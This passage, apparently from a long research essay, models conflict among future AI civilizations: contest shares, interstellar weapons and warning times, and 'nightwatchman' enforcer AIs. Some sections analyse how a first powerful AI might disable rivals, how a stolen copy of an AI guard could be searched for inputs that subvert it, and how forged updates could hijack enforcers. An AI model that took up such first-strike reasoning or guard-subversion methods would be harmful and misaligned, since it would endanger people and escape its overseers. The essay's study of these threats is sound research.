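In the contest model, this would raise the contestable fraction κ. If subversion raised κ from 5% to 50%, two equal rivals would each spend 25% of their resources on arms instead of 2.5% (with m = 1). Defenders could lower κ again by making their machines erase themselves when someone tampered with them, so that the attacker would capture only bare hardware. Software would lose less from this policy than humans would, because erasing a copy is a small loss if another copy is safe elsewhere.

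Theft of a copy can be dangerous even when the owner still has the original. An enemy that stole one copy of a trusted guard could run it millions of times to find a message or situation that made it let the enemy in. This is the same method as Shulman's loyalty testing, used by an attacker instead of the owner. Anything that worked on the stolen copy would probably work on every guard of the same design.

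Suppose a guard's design has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw that the enemy can find. If all guards are identical, the civilization has a 10% chance of losing all of them. If the guards come in ten independent designs and act only when a majority agrees, the enemy needs flaws in at least six designs, which has a probability of about 0.015%. But diversity protects the civilization only if a flaw in one design isn't enough to let the enemy through. If it is enough, ten designs are worse than one, because the chance that at least one has a flaw is 65%.

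Diversity also brings back some of the problems that copying removed. A civilization with ten independent designs has to verify each one, and if their goals differ, the ten groups may have to guard against one another. It could try to give the different designs the same goals. If it could confirm that the goals were the same, this would be safer than using either identical copies or designs with different goals.

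### Whether attackers or defenders of software have the advantage

In the long run, encryption favours the defender. Adding one digit to a binary key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds hardly any work for the owner. A 256-digit binary key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many for any civilization to search. On this view, equally capable mature civilizations would have little to fear from each other's hackers.

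But most break-ins don't involve guessing the key. They exploit mistakes in the software around it, and the effect of searching harder for mistakes is less straightforward. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker gets in if it finds even one flaw that the defender missed. The chance of a successful attack changes with the quality of the search as follows:

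| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | about 10% |

Better tools therefore help the attacker until the search is nearly complete, and only then favour the defender. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, drawing on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, similarly conclude that in cybersecurity, attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, while heavy investment may favour defenders.

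Searches of present-day software are still far from finding every flaw, and somebody has to fix each flaw they do find. If defenders know about all 100 flaws in a program but have repaired only 90, an attacker with equally good tools can find the other ten. Attackers don't exploit most flaws, so the ordinary risk is smaller than the number of flaws suggests. But they may ignore those flaws because they already have an easier way in, and a conqueror would need only one flaw that led to the right machine.

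A civilization could get past this stage with a one-time effort to prove its most important software secure, and then leave that software unchanged. Minds that keep learning would keep changing, so no single proof would secure them for good. A civilization might therefore have to choose between agents that are hard to subvert and agents that can still learn. It could compromise by letting most minds change while small, fixed programs control weapons and copying machines.

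### The race between attack and defence

Even if defence eventually gains the advantage, an attacker might win before then. In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first powerful AI would disable all the others. In their simplest model, the first AI attacks and a later one tries to defend itself. Let L be the lag between them, A the time needed to prepare an attack, and D the time needed to prepare a defence. Both AIs also need a time T to develop the ability to do either.

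The leader can attack at time T + A. The later AI has its defence ready at time L + T + D. T appears on both sides and cancels, so the attack succeeds if

A < L + D

How fast AIs develop matters in this model only if it changes the lag, the attack time or the defence time. A defender has to be faster than the attacker by enough to make up the lag. If the average lag is 60 days, attacks take 6 days and defences take 3, the attacker is almost certain to win. If the lag is 15 days and attacks take 30, its chance of winning falls to about 0.3%, even allowing for some uncertainty in all three times.

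The two philosophers then let the AIs decide whether to attack. Suppose the leader values peace at 50, victory at 100 and a failed attack at 40. It should attack if its chance of winning is above one in six. If it values a failed attack at zero, the chance has to be above one in two. An agent that could replace 90% of its population in ten weeks might lose little from a failed attack, so the neighbours of Shulman's superorganisms would have reason to worry.

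An AI that doesn't know whether it is in the lead has more reason to defend itself, because another AI may attack first. Having more rivals also strengthens the case for defence, since each one might attack and an attacker would have to defeat them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein welcome this, because they think humans would be safer with several powerful AIs than with one. But several cautious AIs would have to keep spending on defence against each other unless they found a way to make binding agreements, whereas a single victor could stop spending on defence against rivals.

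The model assumes that an AI builds a defence once and is safe from then on, which describes a program proved correct better than it describes an army. The model also leaves out bargaining, and it applies most directly to the first years of powerful AI, when a few months' lead could be decisive. MacAskill's Forethought essay considers a much later stage, technological maturity, when a civilization has discovered essentially everything it could. No rival could then gain a lead by inventing a new kind of attack. A civilization with working defences already in place would have a preparation time of zero, and the danger would come mainly from rivals that had more resources or found a flaw it had overlooked.

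## Light-speed delays and the number of independent powers

Treaties, inspections and checks on drifting copies work only if someone can notice a violation and respond before it does much harm. Between stars, noticing and responding each take years. Some writers conclude that a civilization spread over many stars would break up into independent powers that arm themselves because they fear one another. Others think the same distances would leave those powers with almost nothing to fight about.

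### The argument that distance leads to war

The philosopher Émile Torres made the pessimistic case in a 2018 paper in *Futures*, and summarised it that year in the *Nautilus* article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*. Torres argued that settlers on different worlds would change their bodies and minds, and develop their own languages, religions and governments. In time they would struggle to understand one another's intentions, and so to trust one another. This would create a security dilemma, in which even peaceful civilizations could end up heavily armed.

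On Earth, people escape this trap by setting up a government with a monopoly on force, which Thomas Hobbes called a Leviathan. Torres doubts that this could work in space, because police would take too long to arrive. A signal to the nearby star Gliese 581 takes about 20 years. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need about 80, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to get back. Torres doesn't expect deterrence to work either, because with perhaps billions of civilizations, a victim might not know whom to retaliate against. A civilization might then strike first, without malice, because a neighbour could one day become dangerous.

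John Danaher (2018), in *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, reduced the argument to three steps:

1. Keeping the peace in space requires an interstellar Leviathan.
2. Nobody can build one.
3. So if we colonize space, we can't avoid the possibility of a catastrophic war.

Danaher points out that this conclusion is modest, though Torres sometimes seems to want the stronger claim that war is likely. We can infer very little about the defence share from the modest version, because a war can be possible but so improbable that nobody would spend much to guard against it.

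The political scientist Daniel Deudney reached a similar conclusion about places much closer to Earth. His book *Dark Skies* (2020) argues that settling several planets would probably produce an anarchy prone to total war. In international relations, anarchy means the lack of a higher authority that can reliably settle disputes, as Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* explains. Settlers would need to move asteroids, and anyone who can move an asteroid can drop it on a planet. Deudney wants humanity to give up large-scale expansion for at least the next few centuries. But according to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, he says little about advanced AI or digital people, which might diverge more slowly than humans or keep order without a central government.

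### How much delay a government can tolerate

Light takes about four hours to reach Neptune. News took weeks to cross the United States in 1787, so judged by communication delay alone, the solar system would be easier to govern than the thirteen original states. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Light takes about 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, which is about 17 times as long.

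The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He considers delays of hours trivial and compares delays of years or decades to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. In his view, only delays of millennia or more would have even some of the effects that Torres describes. No ancient empire waited decades for a reply, so the comparison depends heavily on people living much longer.

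Distance hinders common government most early on, while settlements are still growing quickly. In the fast economies that Shulman considered, output doubles every three weeks, so it would double almost 150 times before a message to the nearest star got a reply, and the instructions in that reply would be useless. In a mature civilization that had stopped growing and inventing, a century-old order might still make sense.

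AI agents might not need orders. If copies of one agent founded every settlement, they could all follow a policy they had agreed on before leaving. Two settlements that never exchanged a message would still count as one power in the contest model if neither wanted anything the other had. The number of powers would then depend on the number of different sets of goals, so value drift would increase it. If each settlement had a one in 1,000 chance of a lasting change in its goals every thousand years, almost 10% of settlements would have changed after 100,000 years.

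Ćirković also doubts that different minds would fight. He argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards relatives came from natural selection, and that minds that no longer evolve in that way would lose them. This is a fair objection to Torres's use of Hobbes, who was describing humans. But Ćirković also says that anyone who thinks war has other important causes has to prove it, and the economics of conflict provides much of that proof. The parties in the contest model have no aggressive instincts, yet they still arm if force could win them something.

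### More powers with less to take

Torres and Deudney in effect argue that distance raises N, the number of powers in the contest model. But with decisiveness m = 1, going from two powers to a billion at most doubles the share spent on arms, so most of the harm comes from the first few splits into separate powers.

Their critics in effect argue that distance lowers κ, the fraction of output that force could transfer. Danaher thinks that isolated colonies with no shared resources have less reason to fight, and asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. Ćirković suggests that "interstellar warfare" is an oxymoron. The attackers would have severe logistical problems, while the defenders would have better information and shorter supply lines, and could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Anyone who wanted more resources could also go elsewhere, since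 about a billion stars would remain undefended even if civilizations had settled 99% of those in the galaxy. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on whether space settlement would make humanity safer, compares distant settlements to Bolivia and Bhutan, which don't fight because they hardly interact.

These are good arguments against wars of plunder, at least until the unclaimed stars run out. They are weaker against the attacker Torres worries about, who wants to remove a future threat and doesn't need to bring anything home. An attack could also arrive as information. *Space settlement and the time of perils* considers whether a hostile AI could spread between worlds by radio, and notes that somebody at the other end would have to receive it. Some settlements would probably cut themselves off to be safe, which would use few resources but lose them the benefits of trade and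 shared knowledge.

If distance greatly lowers κ, divisions within star systems may raise arms spending more than the lack of a galactic government does. Suppose force could transfer 5% of output between powers in the same system, but only 0.1% between systems. Ten rivals in one system would each spend 4.5% of their resources on arms. A billion internally united systems would each spend about 0.1%, even with no common government.

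### Punishing a cheat many light years away

Two civilizations that can't share a government could still keep an agreement, such as one not to settle certain stars, if each expected the other to punish cheating. If one breaks the agreement, the other, d light years away, finds out d years later, and its response takes at least another d years to arrive. The cheater therefore benefits for at least 2d years before it suffers any consequences.

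Suppose cheating gains g a year during that time and costs l a year for ever afterwards, and the cheat discounts the future at a rate r. The present value of the gain is g(1 − e^(−2rd))/r, and the present value of the later loss is l·e^(−2rd)/r. Cheating doesn't pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which is true when

d ≤ ln(1 + l/g)/(2r)

This gives the following limits:

| Discount rate per year | Greatest distance if l = g | Greatest distance if l = 10g |
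|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35 light years | 120 light years |
| 0.01% | 3,500 light years | 12,000 light years |
| 0.0001% (one part in a million) | 350,000 light years | 1.2 million light years |

Greater patience extends the range of agreements much more than harsher punishment does. An agent ten times as patient can keep agreements over ten times the distance, while making the punishment ten times as harsh multiplies the maximum distance by only about 3.5. Agents that discount by one part in a million could keep agreements across the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years wide. They could not keep agreements with the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, unless the punishment were much harsher than the table assumes.

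Such patience makes sense only if the relationship lasts. If there is a 1% chance each century that it ends for some unrelated reason, such as value drift or the other side's collapse, this has the same effect as discounting by about 0.01% a year. Even perfectly patient agents would then be limited to about 3,500 light years when l = g. The limit is also shorter if the punishment has to come by ship. At half the speed of light, a ship would arrive 3d years after the cheating began, instead of 2d, which reduces every distance in the table by a third.

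The formula assumes that the victim can detect cheating and is willing to punish it, and Forethought gives reasons to doubt both. In its example, Earl on Earth agrees to devote some of his resources to something that Andy in Andromeda values, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl might look the same as one running anything else. Even if Earl discovered the cheating after 2 million years, Andy would already have had 2 million years of benefits. Punishment is even less likely when the victim is a third party. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, the neighbours would have to fight a distant war to punish it, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. Forethought concludes that a system based on punishing violations across millions of light years is bound to fail.

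### How much warning a defender gets

Delay has a very different effect on defence, because light from an attacker's shipyards travels faster than the ships. Suppose a rival d light years away spends τ years visibly building a fleet and then sends it at speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. The defender sees the work begin after d years, and the fleet arrives after τ + d/v years. The warning time is the difference:

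τ + d(1/v − 1)

The table below gives the warning times for a rival 10 light years away that takes five years to build its fleet. The last column assumes that the rival hides the build-up but the defender sees the launch.

| Speed of the fleet | Warning if the build-up is visible | Warning if the build-up is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 95 years | 90 years |
| 50% of light speed | 15 years | 10 years |
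| 99% of light speed | 5.1 years | 37 days |

Light-speed delays put the attacker at a disadvantage. A defender sees a rival ten light years away as it was ten years ago, but anything the rival has launched since then is still on its way, so distance never shortens the warning. When the rival sends a fleet at half the speed of light, its commanders see the target as it was ten years earlier and need another 20 years to get there. The fleet has to be strong enough to beat whatever the defender could build in those 30 years.

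A civilization that could turn its factories over to weapons within a year would need only telescopes and a plan, rather than standing forces, to prepare for a visible attack at half the speed of light. Against a hidden fleet at 99% of the speed of light, it would need defences that were always ready, or could be ready within about five weeks, because at that speed almost all of the warning comes from seeing the preparations.

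Preparations for an attack can be hard to recognise even in plain view. Equipment that launches colony ships could also launch weapons, so a peaceful neighbour's expansion might look like the start of an attack. More than a thousand stars lie within 50 light years of the Sun. If civilizations around a thousand neighbouring stars each began one ambiguous project per century, a defender would see ten a year. If it mobilized each time, and each mobilization used 0.1% of a year's output, it would spend 1% of its output every year. Keeping some defences running permanently would probably use less. Torres's fear of misunderstood neighbours is most convincing in cases like this, where a defender can see its neighbours' projects but can't tell what they are for.

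Neighbours could reduce the ambiguity by building launchers that are obviously unsuitable for war, or by letting inspectors live beside them. The inspectors' reports would still take years to get home, so an inspector who could stop a launch would be more useful than one who could only report it.

### An enforcer in every star system

*AI 2040* (2026), the AI Futures Project's scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, briefly mentions such a scheme in its supplement on space governance. Every probe sent to another star would carry a superintelligent AI, called a nightwatchman, that stops the new colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought developed the idea and links it to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

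In Forethought's version, the nightwatchman would stay powerful enough to defeat anyone else in its star system. It would monitor heavy industry and the creation of new superintelligences, and require every departing probe to carry a copy of the nightwatchman. It would enforce a short list of rules and otherwise leave the inhabitants to govern themselves. People in different systems could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between them, so Earl would no longer have to rely on Andy's word about what Andy's computers were running.

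A nightwatchman, a treaty-enforcing AI that settlers take with them, removes most of the delay in punishing cheats. If the enforcer is five light hours from a cheat, the cheat benefits for ten hours instead of decades, and almost any discount rate is low enough to meet the punishment condition. In the contest model, the colonies would no longer be separate armed powers, though they could remain independent in every other way.

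Nightwatchmen might still use more resources than the arms they replaced. Suppose the monitoring and the force behind it took 0.5% of each system's resources. That would be a saving if independent systems would otherwise spend 5% on arms, but a loss if distance already kept their spending down to 0.1%. Forethought accepts that if defence is much easier than attack in space, each system could govern itself without much fear of its neighbours. It wants nightwatchmen mainly because one rogue system could start a wasteful race for unclaimed resources, cause suffering on an enormous scale, or even destroy everyone else.

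The last of these dangers is speculative. Forethought cites Jordan Stone's catalogue of ways one reckless civilization might destroy all the others. The best-known example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Damon Binder, whom Forethought also cites, estimates a chance of about 25% that a civilization could ever trigger it deliberately. If a civilization could, neither warning nor retaliation would help, and the number of independent powers would matter far more than in the contest model. If each of 100 billion systems had a one in a billion chance per century of trying to trigger vacuum decay, there would be about 100 attempts every century.

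### How local enforcers could fail

Against a danger of that kind, nightwatchmen would have to be almost perfect. Forethought says the expected number of failures, over all systems and all of the future, should be far below one. For 100 billion systems over 10 billion years, keeping the chance of any failure to 1% would require a failure rate of one in 10²³ per system per year. Storing about 50 copies of a trillion-bit program would be enough to keep failures from random damage within that limit, if each bit had a 1% chance of corruption between yearly checks and the copies failed independently. The requirement would be much looser if a rogue system could do nothing worse than attack neighbours who could defend themselves.

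Design flaws are harder to guard against, because every copy shares them. As with guards inside a civilization, using several independent designs makes it less likely that all of them fail but more likely that at least one does. Several designs are therefore safer if a rogue system can do only local harm, but one design is safer if a single rogue system can destroy everything.

Nightwatchmen at different sites could also diverge. One that never changed would keep following its rules, but the inhabitants might learn things its designers never considered and find ways to evade it. If it learned along with them, its goals might change, and nobody nearby would be strong enough to correct it. Forethought proposes that legitimate authorities send out updates, for instance when somebody discovers a new danger or everyone votes for a new rule. An update could take up to 100,000 years to cross the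 galaxy, so different systems would enforce different rules in the meantime. Anyone who learned to forge updates could also take control of every system the forgeries reached.

Rules that covered too much and were too hard to change could prevent moral progress for as long as the nightwatchmen lasted, and rogue systems would get around rules that covered too little. Enforcement would also require extensive surveillance, perhaps of every large industrial site. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules. It suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had carried the galaxies out of one another's reach. Most lives might come after that point, so the long-run average cost could be very small, but nothing would then prevent a civilization from causing suffering in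 its own galaxy.

Everyone able to launch a fast probe would have to accept the scheme before the first such probe left. Shulman gave a similar warning in 2010 about emulations dispersing into space. Forethought would allow very slow probes, or probes that can't copy themselves, to travel without a nightwatchman. If a probe leaves at 10% of the speed of light and a nightwatchman follows ten years later at 99%, the nightwatchman catches up in a little over a year. If the probe travels at 90% of the speed of light, the nightwatchman takes 100 years to catch it. By then the probe is 99 light years away and could have settled any star along its route, and those settlements could have launched probes of their own before the nightwatchman arrived.

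## Attack and defence across interstellar distances

A long warning helps a defender only if stopping an attack takes fewer resources than launching one. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes conditions as defence-dominant when holding territory or resources is much easier and less resource-intensive than taking them, so that even a weak power can keep what it has. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage on Earth until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks settling space could make the advantage permanent, so that whoever first owned a star system could hold it indefinitely.

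If defence dominates, the contestable fraction κ in the contest model would be very small, and civilizations would spend very little on arms. Whether defence dominates depends on what weapons could do over interstellar distances and how many resources a defender would need to stop them.

### A war between two galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each galaxy has a single AI civilization that uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing left to invent. Millidge, who says he isn't a physicist, concludes that the attacker would have to spend far more energy than the defender, and probably more than it could gain by winning. Rob Wiblin presented the argument in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

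The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser, and it could build huge arrays of them around its stars, all aimed at one spot in the defender's galaxy. The space between galaxies is so empty that nearly all the light would arrive. The defender would get no warning of the attack, because no signal could reach it before the beams did. Seeing the arrays would not reveal the plan either, since a peaceful civilization might build similar ones to send power between stars.

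Millidge imagines a combined beam of 10³⁵ watts and says it would vaporize the Earth in 10 microseconds, while Wiblin says a few microseconds. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the correct figure is about two milliseconds. The mistake does not affect the argument.

Focusing the beam is harder than Millidge suggests. Thomas, LeBaron and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search*, looked for laser signals from nearby galaxies and gave the width of the spot that a laser array lights up as

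s = 2Lλ/D

where L is the distance, λ the wavelength and D the width of the array. An array 10 kilometres wide in Andromeda would light up a spot in our galaxy about 10 astronomical units (AU) across, where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge expects arrays thousands of kilometres wide to hit a spot of a few hundred kilometres. With visible light, that would take an array about 0.3 AU wide, or nearly 50 million kilometres. An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, notices the error but overcorrects, with an array at least 2,000 times too wide. A civilization that controls a galaxy could presumably build the larger array. Even if it couldn't, an array 5,000 kilometres wide would spread its light over about 5 million kilometres, and at 10³⁵ watts it would still destroy the Earth in about five minutes.

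The laser's main weakness is that it can't follow a target that changes speed or direction. The attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit after 5 million years. But if a habitat changed its speed by one metre per second, slower than walking pace, just after the light the attacker sees had left it, it would be about 1,000 AU from its expected position when the beam arrived.

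A wider beam would cover more space but do less damage. Suppose destroying a habitat takes at least an hour at the intensity of the Sun's surface, about 60 million watts per square metre. At that intensity, a 10³⁵-watt beam would cover a disc about 300 AU wide. Sweeping it over the whole Milky Way, at one hour per disc, would take about 50 billion years.

So lasers threaten anything that stays near a star or follows a predictable orbit, including planets and the swarms of solar collectors known as Dyson spheres. Millidge suggests that a defender could remove the hydrogen from its stars and divide it among billions of habitats, which would use it as fusion fuel and change course at random. He also suggests sheltering behind a black hole, but according to the critique, the black hole's gravity would bend light inwards and concentrate it on the far side, where the defender is sheltering.

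### Projectiles near the speed of light

A relativistic kill vehicle is a projectile that travels at a large fraction of the speed of light and destroys its target by impact alone. According to Korhonen's *MAD with Aliens* (2013), at 10% of the speed of light each tonne of projectile carries as much energy as 0.1 billion tonnes of TNT. This rises to 3.3 billion tonnes at 50% and 131 billion at 99%. The last figure is about 20 times the explosive power of all the world's nuclear weapons. To hit moving habitats, an attacker needs a weapon that can steer. Millidge expects projectiles to spend the last ten to a hundred thousand years of their flight surveying the defender's galaxy and choosing targets.

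A defender that sees a projectile leave Andromeda has about 280,000 years' warning if the projectile travels at 90% of the speed of light (Millidge and Wiblin give 250,000), and about 25,000 years at 99%. A defender that misses the launch may have almost no warning. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble could spot a simple interstellar probe, travelling at 12% of the speed of light, from 10 to 20 AU away, 12 to 24 hours before it arrived. At 99% of the speed of light, a projectile spotted 20 AU away would arrive about 100 seconds later. To get a year's warning at that speed, the defender would need outposts 99 light years out.

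The defender can blind the projectile's sensors with a laser and push it slightly off course rather than destroy it. The projectile will then almost certainly fly on through empty space. According to the critique, even this push would take a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules to shift a million-tonne projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light 100 kilometres sideways. But such a projectile has about 10²⁶ joules of kinetic energy, so the defender would use about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

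The critique also allows 4,000 seconds for the push, starting when the projectile is one light hour away. But light leaving the projectile at that distance reaches the defender only 400 seconds before impact, so the push would have to be at least ten times as strong. It would still require only about 1/100,000 of the projectile's energy.

Dust would be a cheap defence, because an incoming projectile's speed would supply the energy. A collision with one gram of dust at 99% of the speed of light releases as much energy as 130,000 tonnes of TNT. Millidge suggests laying minefields of dust along the likely approaches, which would damage projectiles and light them up.

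It's less clear how easily a defender could see a cold, dark projectile before it reached the dust. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015) calculates how a fast spacecraft would scatter the faint microwave radiation that fills space, and the New Statesman reports that existing observatories should be able to detect the effect. But a projectile with a one-square-metre front, travelling at 99% of the speed of light, would scatter only a few thousandths of a watt. Radar might work better, since *Electromagnetic Pulse Scattering by a Spacecraft Nearing Light Speed* (2017) finds that a craft near light speed is much easier to detect when approaching than when moving away.

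Such a projectile is also harder to hide inside a galaxy, because collisions with gas could heat its front to over 1,000°C. That assumes a density of one atom per cubic centimetre, which is fairly typical of the Milky Way's disc.

### Invasion fleets

To take over the other galaxy, an attacker eventually has to slow down and land something there. If a ship brakes with a fusion rocket whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, then to stop from 50% of the speed of light it must start braking with 243 times its final mass, nearly all of it fuel. To stop from 90%, it needs about 2.5 million times its final mass. A magnetic sail could brake without fuel by dragging against the thin gas between the stars, but it would give off radiation that the defender could see. In either case, Millidge thinks that a large fleet would be visible for thousands of years before it arrived.

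Reaching an empty galaxy is much easier. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that a civilization spread over many stars could fairly easily launch probes to every reachable galaxy. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to all of those galaxies and to every star in the Milky Way. Most of the resources needed for an invasion would therefore go to overcoming the defenders.

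Millidge expects the attacker to begin with lasers and projectiles, timed to arrive together, and to keep firing for millions of years. It would not see any of the damage until about 5 million years after its first laser shots, so until then it would have to fire without knowing the results. It would send in small self-replicating probes to settle in the wreckage only after wearing down the defences. Any probes that survived could build lasers and fire at targets only hundreds or thousands of light years away.

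### How the balance changes with distance

AI powers could fight wars across the distance to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, but also between neighbouring stars or within one solar system. The table below shows how much of the defender's advantage would remain at these shorter distances. The aiming delay is the time from when light leaves the target to when a laser beam reaches the target's predicted position.

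| Distance | Aiming delay | How far a target moves if it changes speed by 1 m/s | Warning of a projectile at 99% of light speed, seen at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Moon | 2.6 seconds | 2.6 metres | 0.01 seconds |
| Sun to Neptune | 8 hours | 29 kilometres | 2.4 minutes |
| 4.2 light years (nearest star) | 8.4 years | 265,000 kilometres | 15 days |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 63 million kilometres | 10 years |
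| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 160 billion kilometres | 25,000 years |

Millidge finds that the defender has only a small advantage between neighbouring stars, because aiming delays are short and projectiles are harder to distinguish from other moving objects. A star like the Sun could power a beam 2.8 million kilometres wide at the intensity of the Sun's surface. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second would still be inside the beam. Escaping would take a change of more than five metres per second, and the attacker could then try the neighbouring patches of sky.

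Inside a solar system, the attacker may well have the advantage. *Minimum Safe Distances for DE-STAR Space Lasers* (2024) finds that solar-powered laser arrays proposed for deflecting asteroids, including one of 70 gigawatts, would have to stay about 2 AU or more from the Earth for the planet to be safe. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that attackers already have the advantage in space because of progress in weapons and in moving and tracking spacecraft.

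Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Eternity in six hours*, doubts that the defender's advantage grows steadily with distance. In Earth orbit everything is close together, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. A missile takes months to reach Mars, which gives people there time to move. But as civilizations get better at crossing space, whole solar systems could come within easy reach again, and it would be hard for several enemies to share one. War might become impractical again across a galaxy. It is impossible between the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries them apart too fast for even light to cross the gap. He concludes that war is likely on some scales and unlikely on others, and that the answer depends partly on physics nobody knows yet.

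If Sandberg is right, a civilization could be safe from attack from other galaxies and still spend heavily on defence against rivals around its own star.

### Objections

An attacker that wants both surprise and accuracy needs either short distances or very good concealment, because a laser beam can't change course after it is fired and projectiles give some warning. This weakens a natural objection to the defender's advantage, which is that advanced weapons would travel too fast for anyone to see coming.

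The attacker could also send more projectiles than the defender can stop. Suppose a star system can deflect 1,000 projectiles a second, and 10 million arrive within an hour. It will stop 3.6 million, and 6.4 million will get through. If each weighs a tonne and travels at 90% of the speed of light, launching all 10 million takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in three seconds. The defender's energy advantage of up to a million to one suggests that it has enough energy to build more lasers in response, but it has to build them before it knows where and when the attack will come. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a review by Garfinkel and Dafoe which found that missiles probably favour the attacker as both sides invest more.

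Millidge also assumes that the two civilizations are about equally rich and advanced, which makes a stalemate more likely. A large enough advantage in energy would protect a defender against a much richer attacker. But it wouldn't protect a young civilization that still depends on one planet, and Millidge agrees that an established power could destroy one with few resources.

Millidge sets aside wormholes and faster-than-light travel because they would invalidate his whole analysis. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a follow-up on how civilizations might spread, he again warns that new physics could dramatically change his conclusions. An attacker that could get one end of a wormhole into the defender's galaxy would no longer have supply lines that take millions of years to cross, though defenders could use wormholes too.

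People who have thought about these questions give only rough odds. In an online discussion of competition between value systems in space, one commenter put the chance of defence dominance at perhaps 80%, arguing that whoever reaches resources first can protect them with a small fraction of those resources, unless an attacker sends far more. A counterargument in the same discussion was that the most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge attacks. Lukas, a commenter on an essay about the dangers of interstellar travel, put the chance that attackers have the advantage at below 50%, since defenders can move things around unpredictably, but he wasn't very confident. The two estimates are compatible, and both are personal guesses based on much the same arguments.

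Such guesses strongly affect the expected defence share. If a civilization would spend 0.1% on defence when defenders have the advantage and 40% otherwise, someone 80% sure that defenders have the advantage should expect about 8%, and someone 50% sure should expect about 20%.

### What an advantage in defence saves

Suppose an attacker has to spend a times as much as the defender to capture a site, and the site is worth V years of its own output to the attacker. The attack won't pay if the defender has built defences that cost at least V/a years of output. If a fraction u of those defences wears out each year, upkeep takes a share

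uV/a

of the site's output. With V at 100 years and u at 5%, the share is 50% if the defender has a tenfold advantage, 0.5% if it has a thousandfold advantage and 0.0005% if it has a millionfold advantage. The tenfold case might describe neighbouring stars and the millionfold case neighbouring galaxies, though nobody has measured either.

A defender has to spend more against a patient attacker. An attacker that expected to use the site for a very long time might value it at 100,000 years of output instead of 100. The defender would then spend 0.5% even with a millionfold advantage. Its spending therefore depends on how large its advantage is compared with how much a patient attacker values the site.

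War also damages what the attacker hopes to win. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invasion in which the territory loses more value the harder the attacker fights. This strengthens the defender's position. Under this model, aggression would probably be discouraged further if entering the war took a fixed amount of resources. An interstellar attacker would need such resources to cross light years of space.

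A defender could save more by relying on retaliation. Korhonen argues that an attacker escapes punishment only if it finds every essential target, hits them all, permanently destroys the victim's ability to strike back and faces no third power willing to intervene. If the attacker is 90% sure of each, and the four are independent, it has a 34% chance of being punished. At 95%, the chance is about 19%. Korhonen estimates from studies of nuclear strategy that threatening a human power with the loss of 1% to 10% of everything it has is enough to deter it, though an agent that can quickly replace its population may be harder to deter. Retaliatory forces also needn't be on alert, since flights between stars take decades or centuries.

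Making sure that nobody survives is difficult even against humans. Korhonen says that 5,000 survivors could grow back to 7 billion in a little over 700 years at 1% a year, though at that rate it would take about 1,400. A single surviving AI that doubled its numbers every three weeks, the rate in Shulman's fast economies, would have 7 billion copies in less than two years if it could get the hardware.

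### The cost of being hard to hit

Millidge's defender is safe because it has rebuilt its galaxy for war. It has replaced planets, solar collectors and dense computing centres with scattered habitats on random courses. It keeps sensors far out in space, lasers everywhere, and spare factories that stay cold and dark until it needs them. A civilization without rivals would do very little of this, so the resources used count towards the defence share even if no fighting ever occurs. Millidge and Wiblin both expect the defender to be able to spare these resources, but neither estimates the amount.

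Some defensive measures would take little energy. Changing a habitat's speed by a metre per second every few thousand years takes a negligible amount. Lifting all the hydrogen out of the Sun would take less than 0.1% of the energy that fusing it would release. Stars like the Sun fuse only about a tenth of their hydrogen before they swell up and begin to die, so a civilization that fused the rest in reactors might even end up with more energy than if it had left the star alone.

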